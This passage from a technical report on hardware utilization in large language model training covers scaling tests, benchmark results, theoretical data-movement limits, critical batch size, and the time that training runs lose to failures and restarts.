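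A rough calculation shows how this can matter. Each of the model's 32 layers has about 200 million parameters, so a forward pass through one layer with 8,192 tokens takes about 3.3 trillion operations. At half its peak rate, an H100 does these in about 7 milliseconds. If each hop took 5 microseconds, an illustrative figure, the hops would take 0.6 milliseconds on 128 GPUs and about 10 milliseconds on 2,048. The GPU could overlap all of the shorter delay with computation, but not all of the longer one. In the experiment, some exposed communication was unavoidable on more than 128 GPUs.

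Fernandez and colleagues then combined the method with tensor parallelism. Splitting each matrix across four GPUs shrinks the rings from 2,048 GPUs to 512. Tensor parallelism adds its own transfers, but these are fast within a server. On 2,048 GPUs, adding tensor parallelism raised throughput by 52.6 percent and power by only 30 watts per GPU.

The researchers present this as a recommendation for engineers, but it also affects how to interpret the 37 percent loss. Both tests used the same model and the same amount of text per GPU. Raising the remaining 63 percent of per-GPU throughput by 52.6 percent brings it to about 96 percent of its level on 128 GPUs. Most of the loss therefore came from splitting the work in a way that did not suit a large cluster, which engineers could avoid.

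### The same batch on more chips

Utilization fell further in the strong scaling test, and a better layout could not fix the loss. Fernandez and colleagues kept the batch at 32 sequences while increasing the number of GPUs from 16 to 256, using the fastest layout they had found for each size. MFU fell from 40 percent to less than 15 percent, so 16 times as many GPUs made training less than six times as fast.

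With the batch fixed at 32 sequences, 16 GPUs had two sequences each, but 256 GPUs had only one for every eight. The 256 GPUs therefore had to split the model itself into small pieces, which left each GPU little to calculate between exchanges of data. The drop in utilization was especially clear above 32 GPUs. In further tests on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, also with a constant batch, MFU fell by more than 30 percent as the number of GPUs rose from 512 to 2,048.

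A developer may still add more chips if they are available and the model is needed urgently, because finishing sooner can matter more than the wasted chip time.

Faster chips make the problem worse because they finish their arithmetic sooner, which leaves less time to overlap with data transfers. An H100 has about 3.2 times the BF16 peak of its predecessor, the A100, but its links to other GPUs in the same server are only 1.5 times as fast, and the network between servers is only twice as fast. With the best layout for each chip, MFU was 59.7 percent on A100s and 40.8 percent on H100s, though the H100s were still about 2.2 times as fast.

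Most of these tests used a model with 7 billion parameters, and none used one with more than 70 billion. Nearly all relied on fully sharded data parallelism, and the researchers did not test hybrid sharding, which gathers parameters only within smaller groups of chips. All the H100 clusters used the same kind of network. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what to expect from a much larger model, although the mechanism applies to any cluster.

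### Llama 3 on 8,192 and 16,384 chips

Meta's figures for Llama 3 405B show how much strong scaling reduced utilization in a real training run, with the batch held at about 16 million tokens in every configuration.

| GPUs | Sequence length | Copies of the model | Sequences per copy | FLOP/s per GPU | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 tokens | 64 | 32 | 430 trillion | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 tokens | 128 | 16 | 400 trillion | 41% |
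| 16,384 | 131,072 tokens | 8 | 16 | 380 trillion | 38% |

Doubling the number of GPUs made training 1.86 times as fast, so the same amount of training took about 7.5 percent more GPU-hours. Meta says MFU fell from 43 to 41 percent because each copy of the model had fewer sequences to process.

In the pipeline formula, PP is 16 because each copy had 16 pipeline stages. If every micro-batch contained one sequence, M fell from 32 to 16. Meta did not publish V for these runs, but each stage held about eight of the model's 126 layers, so V could have been as high as 8, with one layer in each piece. With V = 8, idle time would rise from 15/256 of working time (about 6 percent) on 8,192 GPUs to 15/128 (about 12 percent) on 16,384.

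This increase would make each GPU about 5 percent slower, reducing its speed from 430 trillion FLOP/s to 407 trillion, close to the 400 trillion that Meta measured. Pipeline idle time alone therefore accounts for most of the drop, though this depends on the assumed V. With V = 4, the formula would give 389 trillion, a larger drop than Meta measured.

Adding chips did not cause the lower figure for long sequences, because the number of GPUs stayed the same. Each copy also still had 16 sequences, so the formula gives the same idle time. The GPUs did have to split each sequence into parts and exchange keys and values, but Meta describes the resulting delay as negligible. Document masks also gave some GPUs more attention work than others, and the 38 percent figure depends heavily on how Meta counted attention.

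### Clusters that kept their utilization

Google's tests on TPU v4 chips are the main evidence that utilization need not fall. Google trained two series of GPT-style models on 64 to 2,048 chips. In the first, the parameter count grew in proportion to the number of chips, from 32 billion to 1 trillion, and MFU was between 45 and 56 percent. In the second, the parameter count grew with the square root of the number of chips, from 18 billion to 101 billion, and MFU was between 44 and 50 percent. Google concluded that efficiency stayed the same or increased as the systems grew.

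Google chose what to measure, so these tests show what a well-tuned system can do rather than what a typical one does. The second series is the more demanding because parameters per chip fell almost sixfold. Even so, its largest model had 14 times as many parameters as the model Fernandez and colleagues trained on the same number of GPUs.

Larger models can improve utilization when their arithmetic grows faster than their communication. When chips split each matrix between them, doubling the model's hidden size quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data they exchange. With fully sharded data parallelism, this advantage largely disappears, because both the arithmetic and the data each chip must collect are proportional to the number of parameters. That may be why Fernandez and colleagues found more exposed communication and lower utilization in larger models, the opposite of what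 Google's results suggest. In their tests, giving each GPU longer sequences improved utilization because it added arithmetic without adding transfers.

MFU also fell only slightly, from 56.0 to 54.2 percent, when Korthikanti and colleagues went from 280 to 2,240 A100s and made the batch eight times larger. The table compares the results.

| Test | Chips | What grew with the cluster | Effect on MFU |
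|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 16 to 256 H100s | Nothing | Fell from 40% to under 15% |
| Fernandez and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 128 to 2,048 H100s | Batch | Fell by 37% of its value |
| Korthikanti and colleagues, 530 billion parameters | 280 to 2,240 A100s | Batch | Fell from 56.0% to 54.2% |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | Nothing | Fell from 43% to 41% |
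| Google, 32 billion to 1 trillion parameters | 64 to 2,048 TPU v4s | Model size | Stayed between 45% and 56% |

The amount of work per chip explains these results much better than the number of chips. The lowest MFU comes from one of the smallest clusters, and the largest cluster lost only two percentage points when it doubled in size. In the strong scaling test on 256 GPUs, each GPU had about 21 trillion operations to do per step, which would take 22 milliseconds at peak speed. In Llama 3's training on 16,384 GPUs, each had about 2,600 trillion, which would take 2.6 seconds. At peak speed, a 20-millisecond delay would nearly double the length of a step in the first case and add less than 1% in the second.

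The batch size limits how many chips can share a step before each has too little work. The network and the layout determine how long the chips wait. If all three stay constant, adding chips lowers utilization, but developers rarely hold them constant.

### Benchmarks on 8,000 to 10,000 chips

Newer results for large clusters come from MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark run by MLCommons that measures how quickly a system can train a model to a set level of quality. In June 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to the benchmark's target on up to 8,192 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs. The last two columns are calculated from CoreWeave's times, which appear in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026).

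| GB300 GPUs | Minutes to target | Speedup over 2,048 GPUs | Share of ideal speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 2.7 | 69% |

The second doubling made training only 1.53 times as fast, so CoreWeave's description of "near-linear scaling efficiency" overstates the gain from that step. Results listed by the technology site Wccftech show an even smaller speedup on the older GB200 GPUs. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 of them cut the time from 4.38 to 3.34 minutes, a speedup of 1.31.

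Losses of this size also occur with far fewer or less closely connected chips. In the same round, Cisco reported 76 to 80 percent efficiency when it doubled the number of GPUs in tests on language models with only 8 and 20 billion parameters.

MLPerf times do not translate directly into MFU, because they also depend on how many tokens the model needs to reach the target. A larger batch keeps more chips busy but may require more tokens, in which case the time falls by less than MFU alone would suggest. Such effects can be large. In another result from the June round, Hewlett Packard Enterprise cut the time for Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of 72 GPUs without using faster hardware. Shortening the warm-up, a phase in which training starts with small updates, reduced the time from 475 to 158 minutes, and also reducing the batch size brought it down to 50 minutes.

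Measurements of throughput avoid this problem. In August 2026, NVIDIA reported that DeepSeek-V3 ran at 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on 256 GB300s, or about a third of the chip's FP8 peak. On 1,024 GPUs, throughput per GPU was 98.5 percent of that. The slower network between racks had to carry more traffic, but the transfers still happened during computation, so they added little time.

The November 2026 round, MLPerf Training v6.1, was the first to include Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of chips. According to NVIDIA (2026), 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes for the same number of GB300s. Scaling efficiency from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs was above 97 percent, compared with 69 percent when CoreWeave also quadrupled its number of chips in the previous round. The difference is at least partly due to the starting point, since for the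 same batch, each GPU in a cluster of 256 handles eight times as much of it as each GPU in a cluster of 2,048.

*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that the largest systems in the November round had 10,240 GPUs. NVIDIA used GB300s and Microsoft Azure used GB200s. NVIDIA's run was the fastest of the round on DeepSeek-V3. The announcement shows that runs of this size work, but it gives no training time for either system, so it doesn't show how efficient they are.

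Some companies now own far more chips, but xAI's leaked 11 percent may be a fleet average and is weak evidence about scaling. Llama 3's layout is a better guide. If it were extended to 131,072 GPUs, with the same batch and 128 GPUs per copy, there would be 1,024 copies of the model with two sequences each. Under the same assumptions as before, idle time in the pipeline would be 94 percent of working time, which would reduce MFU from 43 to about 23 percent even if communication took no longer. To avoid this, developers would need a larger batch, a shorter pipeline, or a model with more arithmetic for each chip to do.

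## How large can a run become before utilization collapses?

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that a three-month training run would begin to lose utilization at about 10²⁸ FLOP and become impossible at about 10³¹. The largest runs of 2026 used roughly 10²⁷. Engineers cannot yet test these limits directly, because 10²⁸ FLOP in three months would take about 3 million H100s at 40 percent utilization. The estimates are theoretical, based on how fast chips could exchange data in such a run, and either could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

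### Why steps have to get shorter

The analysis assumes a three-month run because developers do not want to release a model that is already out of date. It also assumes about 20 training tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 gives the best model for a given amount of computation. A model with ten times as many parameters then needs ten times as many tokens and a hundred times as much computation. The table shows the results for batches of 4 million tokens.

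| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Steps | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 5 million | 1.6 seconds |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 50 million | 0.16 seconds |
| 100 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 500 million | 0.016 seconds |

From one row to the next, the run needs a hundred times as many chips but does only ten times as much arithmetic per step, so each chip has a tenth as much work per step. The same shortage of work pushed MFU below 15 percent when Fernandez and colleagues spread a small batch over 256 GPUs.

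### Critical batch size

Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient for all the training text. While the estimate is noisy, doubling the batch makes each step about twice as useful. Once it is precise, more text adds little. The critical batch size marks the transition. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, derive the cost of large batches from a formula that McCandlish and colleagues published in 2018:

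tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, a model needs twice the minimum number of tokens to reach a given quality. Quadrupling the batch raises this to five times the minimum, so computation rises 2.5-fold while the number of steps falls by only 37.5 percent. MFU does not measure this waste, because the extra tokens count as useful work.

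### The latency limit

Latency is the shortest time an operation can take, however little data or arithmetic it involves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and doubled it to 9 microseconds to allow for sending the result to other chips. In the large runs of 2024, one multiplication on one GPU typically took 1 to 10 milliseconds, so latency hardly mattered.

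The simplified network has 100 layers with two matrices each. A forward pass takes 200 multiplications, each of which needs the result of the one before. Passing the error back takes another 200, and the chips can calculate the parameters' gradients at the same time. At 9 microseconds per multiplication, one training step therefore lasts at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.

Three months contain about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can process 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 440 trillion parameters. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the largest possible run is 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP, however many chips are added.

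In a run at that limit, most chips would be idle at any moment because the batch would be in other layers. Keeping a 100-stage pipeline full requires dividing the batch into about 200 micro-batches. Each chip then performs six multiplications per micro-batch, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The resulting 1,200 multiplications per step take 10.8 milliseconds.

Since the steps are three times as long, the run has time for a third as many tokens and can train a model with a third as many parameters. Total compute falls to a ninth, about 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph round to 3 × 10³⁰. This is the largest run that latency would allow at good utilization.

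### The bandwidth limit

In clusters built from eight-GPU H100 servers, bandwidth (the amount of data a connection can carry per second) becomes a problem long before latency does. When several servers split a matrix, halving the width and height of each server's slice cuts its arithmetic to a quarter but its network traffic only to half. Below a certain slice size, the arithmetic finishes before the data arrives.

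By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, each H100 server needs a slice at least 26,400 numbers wide and must process at least 591 tokens at a time. The resulting multiplication takes about 104 microseconds at full speed. Replacing 9 microseconds with 104 in the previous calculation makes the largest efficient run 134 times smaller (11.6 squared), or about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

A run can still grow past this point, but with lower utilization. A matrix multiplication can be pictured as a cube whose sides are the matrix's width, its height and the number of tokens. The cube's volume represents arithmetic, and its surface represents data to move. Dividing the cube among eight times as many chips halves each side of a chip's piece, so each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data. If data movement limits the speed, each step takes a quarter of the time, so training is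 four times as fast on eight times as many chips.

In general, utilization then falls in proportion to N^(−1/3), where N is the number of chips. If engineers can also divide the work along a fourth dimension, such as the model's layers, it falls as N^(−1/4). At the latency limit, more chips do not shorten the step, so utilization falls as 1/N. The table shows the effect of using eight times as many chips.

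| What limits the run | Utilization formula | Total speed | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Constant | 8 times | Unchanged |
| Bandwidth, four dimensions | N^(−1/4) | 4.8 times | Falls to 59% of its value |
| Bandwidth, three dimensions | N^(−1/3) | 4 times | Falls to 50% |
| Latency | 1/N | No change | Falls to 12.5% |

### The thresholds for different chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also wrote a simulation that searches for the fastest way to combine data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. They define the end of efficient scaling as the point where MFU falls below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. The table gives that point in FLOP for three-month runs. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast interconnect within a server.

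| Hardware | Ordinary models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, latency ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The H100 loses efficiency at a smaller scale than the A100 because its arithmetic sped up more than its memory and network did. For ordinary models, lower latency alone raises the scale at which efficiency drops by a factor of 5, and connecting all the GPUs with NVLink alone raises it by a factor of 20. Both together raise it by a factor of 2,500, because either one alone leaves the other bottleneck in place.

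Several assumptions make these results optimistic. The simulated chips never fail, and the calculation leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens. The 9-microsecond figure also assumes that network delay does not grow with the number of chips. With the ring method that slowed Fernandez and colleagues' clusters, every added chip lengthens the delay.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

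The latency limit depends on the square of a simple ratio:

largest run ∝ (batch size × training time ÷ (layers × latency))²

The ratio determines how many tokens the run can process. More tokens also justify a larger model, so the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the size limit for an efficient run.

| Assumption | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
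|---|---|
| Original values | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Nine months instead of three | 2.3 × 10³¹ |
| Llama 3 405B's batch (16 million tokens) and 126 layers | 2.6 × 10³¹ |
| Latency of 0.9 microseconds | 2.5 × 10³² |
| 1,000 tokens per active parameter, as for Beam | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Nine months is a plausible upper limit for training time. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, but it calculates that a developer planning a run longer than about nine months would do better to wait for improved chips and methods.

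The last row is the most worrying for developers. Beam's ratio of tokens to active parameters was about 50 times the assumed ratio, and a model with such a high ratio reaches the limit on tokens after far less computation. Larger batches would offset some of the loss, since Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens.

The bandwidth limit is even more sensitive, because it depends on the fourth power of the slice width. If the network were half as fast, each slice would have to be twice as wide, and the largest efficient run would be 16 times smaller.

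### How fast batches can grow

In the simulation, the batch grows with the sixth root of training compute, reaching about 27 million tokens at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived this rate from McCandlish and colleagues' theory, which links the critical batch size to gradient noise. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) later tested the theory directly and found that its noise measure underestimated the critical batch size of two language models by several orders of magnitude.

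Other researchers have found that the critical batch size grows faster. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that it rises with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. By their formula, the batch at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP could be about 106 million tokens, four times as large as in the simulation. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates that this faster growth would move the point where utilization starts to fall to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even steeper formula from DeepSeek would move it to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

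Bergsma and colleagues later obtained an exponent of 0.46, almost the same as that of Zhang and colleagues, with different data, model designs and training methods. They also found that the critical batch size does not depend on model size. This agreement suggests that a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP is too low. However, in one of their largest tests, they trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use more than 2,000 times as many tokens.

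Merrill and colleagues took saved copies of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from different points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The largest batch that did not noticeably harm learning grew quickly early in training, then leveled off at about 17 million tokens. If that plateau also applied to much larger runs, even the simulation's 27 million tokens would be too many. The tests were short, though, and longer ones might have shown that the models could recover from larger batches.

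Developers can make better use of large batches by starting with a small batch and increasing it during training. As the critical batch size rose, Merrill and colleagues doubled their batch size twice, which let them train the smaller model in 43 percent fewer steps with slightly better results.

The formula for critical batch size may also fail under a now common training method that keeps the size of parameter updates constant for most of the run. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that under this method, larger batches needed more text to reach modest quality but less text to reach high quality. That would favor large runs, but the largest batch tested was 7.5 million tokens.

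### Shallower and sparser models

Halving the number of layers in a network while keeping the same number of parameters would quadruple the limits, because each step would contain half as many operations in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to estimate how depth grows with parameter count. Their formula gives 120 layers for a model with 405 billion parameters, close to Llama 3's 126. The formula describes the depths developers usually choose, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much quality a shallower model would lose.

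The effect of mixture-of-experts designs is harder to predict. These models do less arithmetic per token, which lowers the limit, but they may also tolerate larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the batch can grow with the square root of the sparsity factor, the ratio of total to active parameters. Under this assumption, the two effects cancel exactly in their formula for the largest efficient run.

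The simulation also sends each token to a single expert and gives all experts equal work. Real networks can be much less predictable. *X-MoE* (2025) measured how long it took to exchange tokens between experts on the US supercomputer Frontier. The time was fairly stable from 32 to 256 GPUs and rose sharply beyond that. With 512 and 1,024 GPUs, some exchanges took over 500 milliseconds, three times as long as an entire step for the 10-trillion-parameter model in the first table. The paper suggests that traffic between racks competed with traffic from other users' jobs, which would be less of a problem in a cluster that trains a single model.

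### How close the runs of 2026 are

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with nearly 10²⁷ operations, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI: AI Loops 101*. This is about a twentieth of the H100 threshold of 2 × 10²⁸. If the total includes reinforcement learning, pretraining alone was even further below the threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would pass 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2028 and 2 × 10²⁸ later that year. They would reach the absolute latency limit around 2033.

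The necessary data centers may exist by then. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the site could deliver about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the 1 to 5 gigawatt campuses discussed for 2030 could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Runs of this size are large enough to lose utilization on 2024 hardware but are well short of the latency limit. Developers may run out of money before they reach that limit, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

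OpenAI's next cluster would not reach the threshold either. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* reports plans to use 400,000. If these were Blackwell GPUs training one model at 40 percent of their BF16 peak, they would deliver about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months.

### What newer hardware changes

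*Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) repeats both 2024 thresholds without adjusting them for newer chips. It also describes the latency limit as the point where a step becomes shorter than the delay between servers, but in the original calculation, a step at the limit still lasts 400 times as long as that delay.

NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks should raise the limit that bandwidth sets on run size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas give a rough estimate if the whole rack replaces the H100 server in them. Suppose each Blackwell GPU has a BF16 peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, reads 8 terabytes per second from memory, and has the same network bandwidth outside the rack as an H100 has outside its server. The shortest efficient multiplication then takes about 31 microseconds instead of 104, and the largest efficient run grows 11-fold, to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

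The larger group of GPUs would have shortened that time ninefold on its own. Blackwell's faster arithmetic cancels most of the gain, because the chips finish computing sooner but still depend on the same outside network. The estimate also assumes that transfers within the rack take no time and that the batch stays at 4 million tokens. Under these assumptions, bandwidth would begin to reduce utilization at about 200 times the scale of GPT-6 Astra.

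## How much time is lost that the percentage does not show?

Engineers usually measure MFU over steps that run normally, so it leaves out the time a run loses to crashes, restarts and repeated work. These losses took less than 10 percent of the time for Llama 3 405B but about 23 percent for Beam. Multiplying a published MFU by all of a run's chip-hours will therefore overestimate the computation that produced the model.

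### Effective training time

Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress that it keeps. Some developers call it goodput, short for "good throughput". *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: if a system spends 10 percent of its time recovering from failures, its goodput is 0.9 times its normal throughput.

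When a failed chip stops the run, the operators' software has to find the faulty machine, replace it, reconnect the chips and load the latest checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model and its training state. Any training steps since that checkpoint have to run again.

During 54 days of Llama 3 405B's pretraining, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours on average. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change the training data, and the other 419 were unplanned. Meta traced about 78 percent of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated systems handled all but three without significant help from staff.

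Meta still reported more than 90 percent effective training time. The run therefore lost less than 130 hours, or under 17 minutes per interruption on average.

Part of that loss depends on how often the software saves a checkpoint. If it saves one every 30 minutes, a crash destroys 15 minutes of work on average. At Llama 3's rate of unplanned interruptions, the lost work alone would take up about 8 percent of the run's time.

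Saving checkpoints more often reduces the lost time but can slow normal training. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, tested saving a checkpoint after every step. On 2,048 GPUs, a standard method paused training for 6.8 seconds each time and cut MFU to 40 percent of its normal value. ByteDance's method, which copies the data while training continues, reduced MFU by less than 1 percent.

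### Utilization over the whole run

Run-wide utilization is a run's total model FLOPs divided by what all its chip-hours could have delivered at peak, downtime included. It is roughly the product of two figures:

run-wide utilization ≈ MFU × effective training time

A run with 40 percent MFU and 90 percent effective training time has a run-wide utilization of 0.40 × 0.90, or 36 percent. For Llama 3, an MFU of 41 percent and an effective training time of at least 90 percent give a run-wide utilization of at least 37 percent.

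The lower figure, 36 percent, is the right multiplier for total chip-hours, because they include time the chips spent waiting for a restart or repeating lost steps. For 10,000 H100s running in BF16 for 90 days, 36 percent gives 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with 3.1 × 10²⁵ at 40 percent. If a developer has already removed that time from its chip-hours, the right multiplier is the MFU of 40 percent, because using 36 percent would subtract the losses twice.

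*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse, dividing a model's computation by the product of MFU and goodput to find how much hardware the model needs. If that product is 36 percent, a model that takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train needs enough chip time for 10²⁶ operations at peak.

Chip-hours sometimes cover more than the run that produced the final model. If a tenth of them went to an earlier, abandoned attempt, run-wide utilization in the example would fall from 36 to 32.4 percent. Effective training time may not reflect this loss, because the abandoned attempt could have run without crashing.

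### Beam's slow restarts

Beam's pretraining run had 103 recoveries. The median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, with 5.5 minutes spent detecting the failure, shutting down the job and rescheduling it, and 4.2 minutes spent starting the training software.

The run then took much longer to regain its normal speed. MFU took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90 percent of its usual level and 50 minutes to reach 95 percent. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it was back to normal speed. Reflection AI estimates that a typical restart loses about an hour in total.

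The run kept the progress from these slow steps, so they count as effective training time. They instead lower the average MFU, which was 18 percent, compared with 21 percent in normal operation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an effective training time of 77.0 percent for the whole run. Multiplying this by 18 percent gives a run-wide utilization of 13.9 percent. Using 21 percent would give 16.2 percent, which is too high because neither factor would then account for the warm-up.

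The product can be checked against the size of the model and its training data. At six operations per active parameter per token, training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Pretraining lasted 21.9 days, but Reflection AI used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of them. In the remaining 20.2 days, the 6,144 GPUs could have performed 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations at peak, so utilization was 13.9 percent, the same as the product. Over the full 21.9 days it was 12.8 percent, and an analyst who knew only the start and end dates would need this lower figure.

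The report's introduction highlights 21 percent MFU in normal operation and 92.3 percent goodput "toward the end". Multiplying them gives 19.4 percent, about 40 percent higher than the actual result. The goodput figure covers only the last fifth of the steps, after engineers relaunched the run with better fault detection and a different checkpoint frequency. Before the relaunch, goodput was 73.2 percent.

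Typical restarts explain only a small part of the lost time. At the median of 9.7 minutes, 103 recoveries would take about 17 hours. The run saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 10 minutes at normal speed, so repeating half an interval after each crash would add about 9 hours. Together these make roughly one day, but the run lost 4.6 days, or 23 percent of 20.2 days. Most of the loss probably came from a few much longer interruptions. Reflection AI mentions several power problems that made its entire fleet unusable.

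### What developers count as effective

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, note that the definition of productive time is "open to interpretation". For Meta's research clusters, they count time waiting in a queue as lost but try to ignore crashes caused by users' code. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) tracks scheduling, hardware setup, software compilation and shutdown as separate phases. These phases matter more in its jobs of 10 to 12 hours than in a run lasting months.

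Goodput is the share of training time spent on "useful new steps". Google's *Gemini* (2023) reports a goodput of 97 percent for the largest training job, up from 85 percent. The chips kept spare copies of the model in memory, so the run could recover without fetching a checkpoint from storage.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing, but about 4.5 percent of the computed steps were repeats or were in stretches of training that engineers rolled back while debugging the model. If those steps took as long as the others, about 89 percent of the run's time went to steps whose results were kept. Jouppi and colleagues cite 93 percent as the goodput of Gemini 2.5 and describe the older 97 percent as "a similar measure", but 89 percent is the fairer figure to compare with it.

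Gemini 2.5 trained on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in different data centers, and hardware failed several times an hour. When part of the system failed, the rest resumed training after tens of seconds instead of waiting 10 minutes or more for replacements. Throughput was about 97 percent of normal until the missing chips returned. The 93.4 percent figure appears to count these slower periods in full.

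ByteDance reports that productive training time made up "up to 97%" of elapsed time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Wan and colleagues count the time needed to detect a fault, find its source, restart and repeat lost steps as unproductive. The 97 percent is the peak of a running average that later slipped, partly because new code for training on long texts caused several failures.

| Run | Chips | Effective training time | What the figure covers |
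|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0, largest job | TPU v4 | 97% | New, useful steps only |
| Llama 3 405B | Up to 16,384 H100 | Over 90% | Useful training in a 54-day period |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 TPU v5p | 93.4% | All computing, including repeated steps |
| Gemini 2.5, adjusted | Same | About 89% | Without repeated and rolled-back steps |
| ByteDance job | 9,600 GPUs | Up to 97% | Highest running average of productive time |
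| Beam | 6,144 B300 | 77.0% | Steps kept in the final model |

MFU can also change a great deal during a run. ByteDance's engineers kept improving the software while training two models, and MFU rose to 1.25 times its initial level for the ordinary model and 1.58 times for the mixture-of-experts model. If the second model's MFU had started at 25 percent, it would have ended at about 40 percent. Multiplying the final MFU by effective training time would then overstate utilization over the whole run, even if both figures were accurate.

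### Failures on 100,000 GPUs

A larger cluster fails more often and can take longer to restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 to 97 percent effective training time for a job on about 32,000 of Meta's GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, it predicts a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery each time. That would leave 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44 percent.

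Reconnecting the chips slows recovery. It took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first step after a restart can also take several minutes because the software has to compile code and load data. A normal step takes about 20 seconds.

Meta's solution is to let the healthy part of the cluster keep training. In a test on about 98,000 H100s, the researchers ran 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters, each on 8,192 GPUs. When they shut down one copy, the other 11 paused and then continued. Losing the copy and later readmitting it stopped the whole cluster for about 3 minutes in total.

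If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, the cluster trains with all 12 copies for 8 minutes, with 11 copies for 7 minutes, and not at all for 3 minutes. Effective training time is (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18, or 80 percent. Both this figure and the 44 percent are calculations, not averages from a long run.

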